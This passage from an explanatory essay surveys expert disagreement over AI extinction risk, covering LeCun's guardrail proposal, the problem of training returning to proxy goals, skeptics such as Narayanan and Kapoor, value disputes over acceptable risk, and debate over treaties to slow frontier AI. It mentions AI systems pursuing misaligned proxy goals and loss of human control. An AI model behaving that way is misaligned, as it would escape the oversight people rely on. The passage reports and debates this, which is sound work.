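LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero, according to Field. He doesn't expect today's language models to lead to human-level AI. In his view, engineers will make advanced AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, by gradually improving real designs. In August 2025 he proposed building systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails that include empathy and submission to humans.

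That proposal is a plan for alignment, so LeCun disputes premises 5 and 6 more than the idea that goals matter. If safety is part of building a product that works, companies will work on it in the normal course of business. The guardrails are difficult to build because a system that must never hurt anyone has to recognise harm in situations its designers never imagined. If it learns to do that by training, the problem of proxies returns. Aircraft engineers also learned a lot from crashes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody will survive the equivalent failure in AI.

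Other researchers doubt that there is a special problem to solve. Van Erven called the extinction questions "baseless speculation" and worried that they drew attention away from more urgent matters. Narayanan and Kapoor still consider AI a normal technology, although after July they began to treat loss of control as urgent. People with these doubts reject premise 1 or premise 2, but they can't explain which in a survey that covers only the likelihood of extinction.

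### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Yudkowsky and LeCun both want humanity to survive, and they disagree mostly about facts, such as whether training can produce reliable goals and whether developers will be able to learn from their mistakes. Researchers can already study parts of these questions, for example by checking whether methods that make one generation of models safe still work on the next. The date of AGI is also a factual question, and many of the specialists in the February survey chose how they wanted to spend their money based on when they expected AGI to arrive.

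Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed about the facts. Suppose everyone accepted that superintelligence carried a 2% risk of extinction. Aaronson would go ahead with building it, since 2% is the limit he gave. Häggström would still ask who had consented to the risk, a dying patient might want to hurry, and a longtermist might want to wait for decades. These people differ over values, and surveying AI researchers can't settle who is right, because knowing how to train neural networks doesn't make someone an expert on what we owe the sick or future generations.

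Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger, but one left Anthropic and the other stayed. They disagree about strategy, which is also the subject of much of the argument over slowing down. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a treaty to be very difficult, and conclude that governments should start at once.
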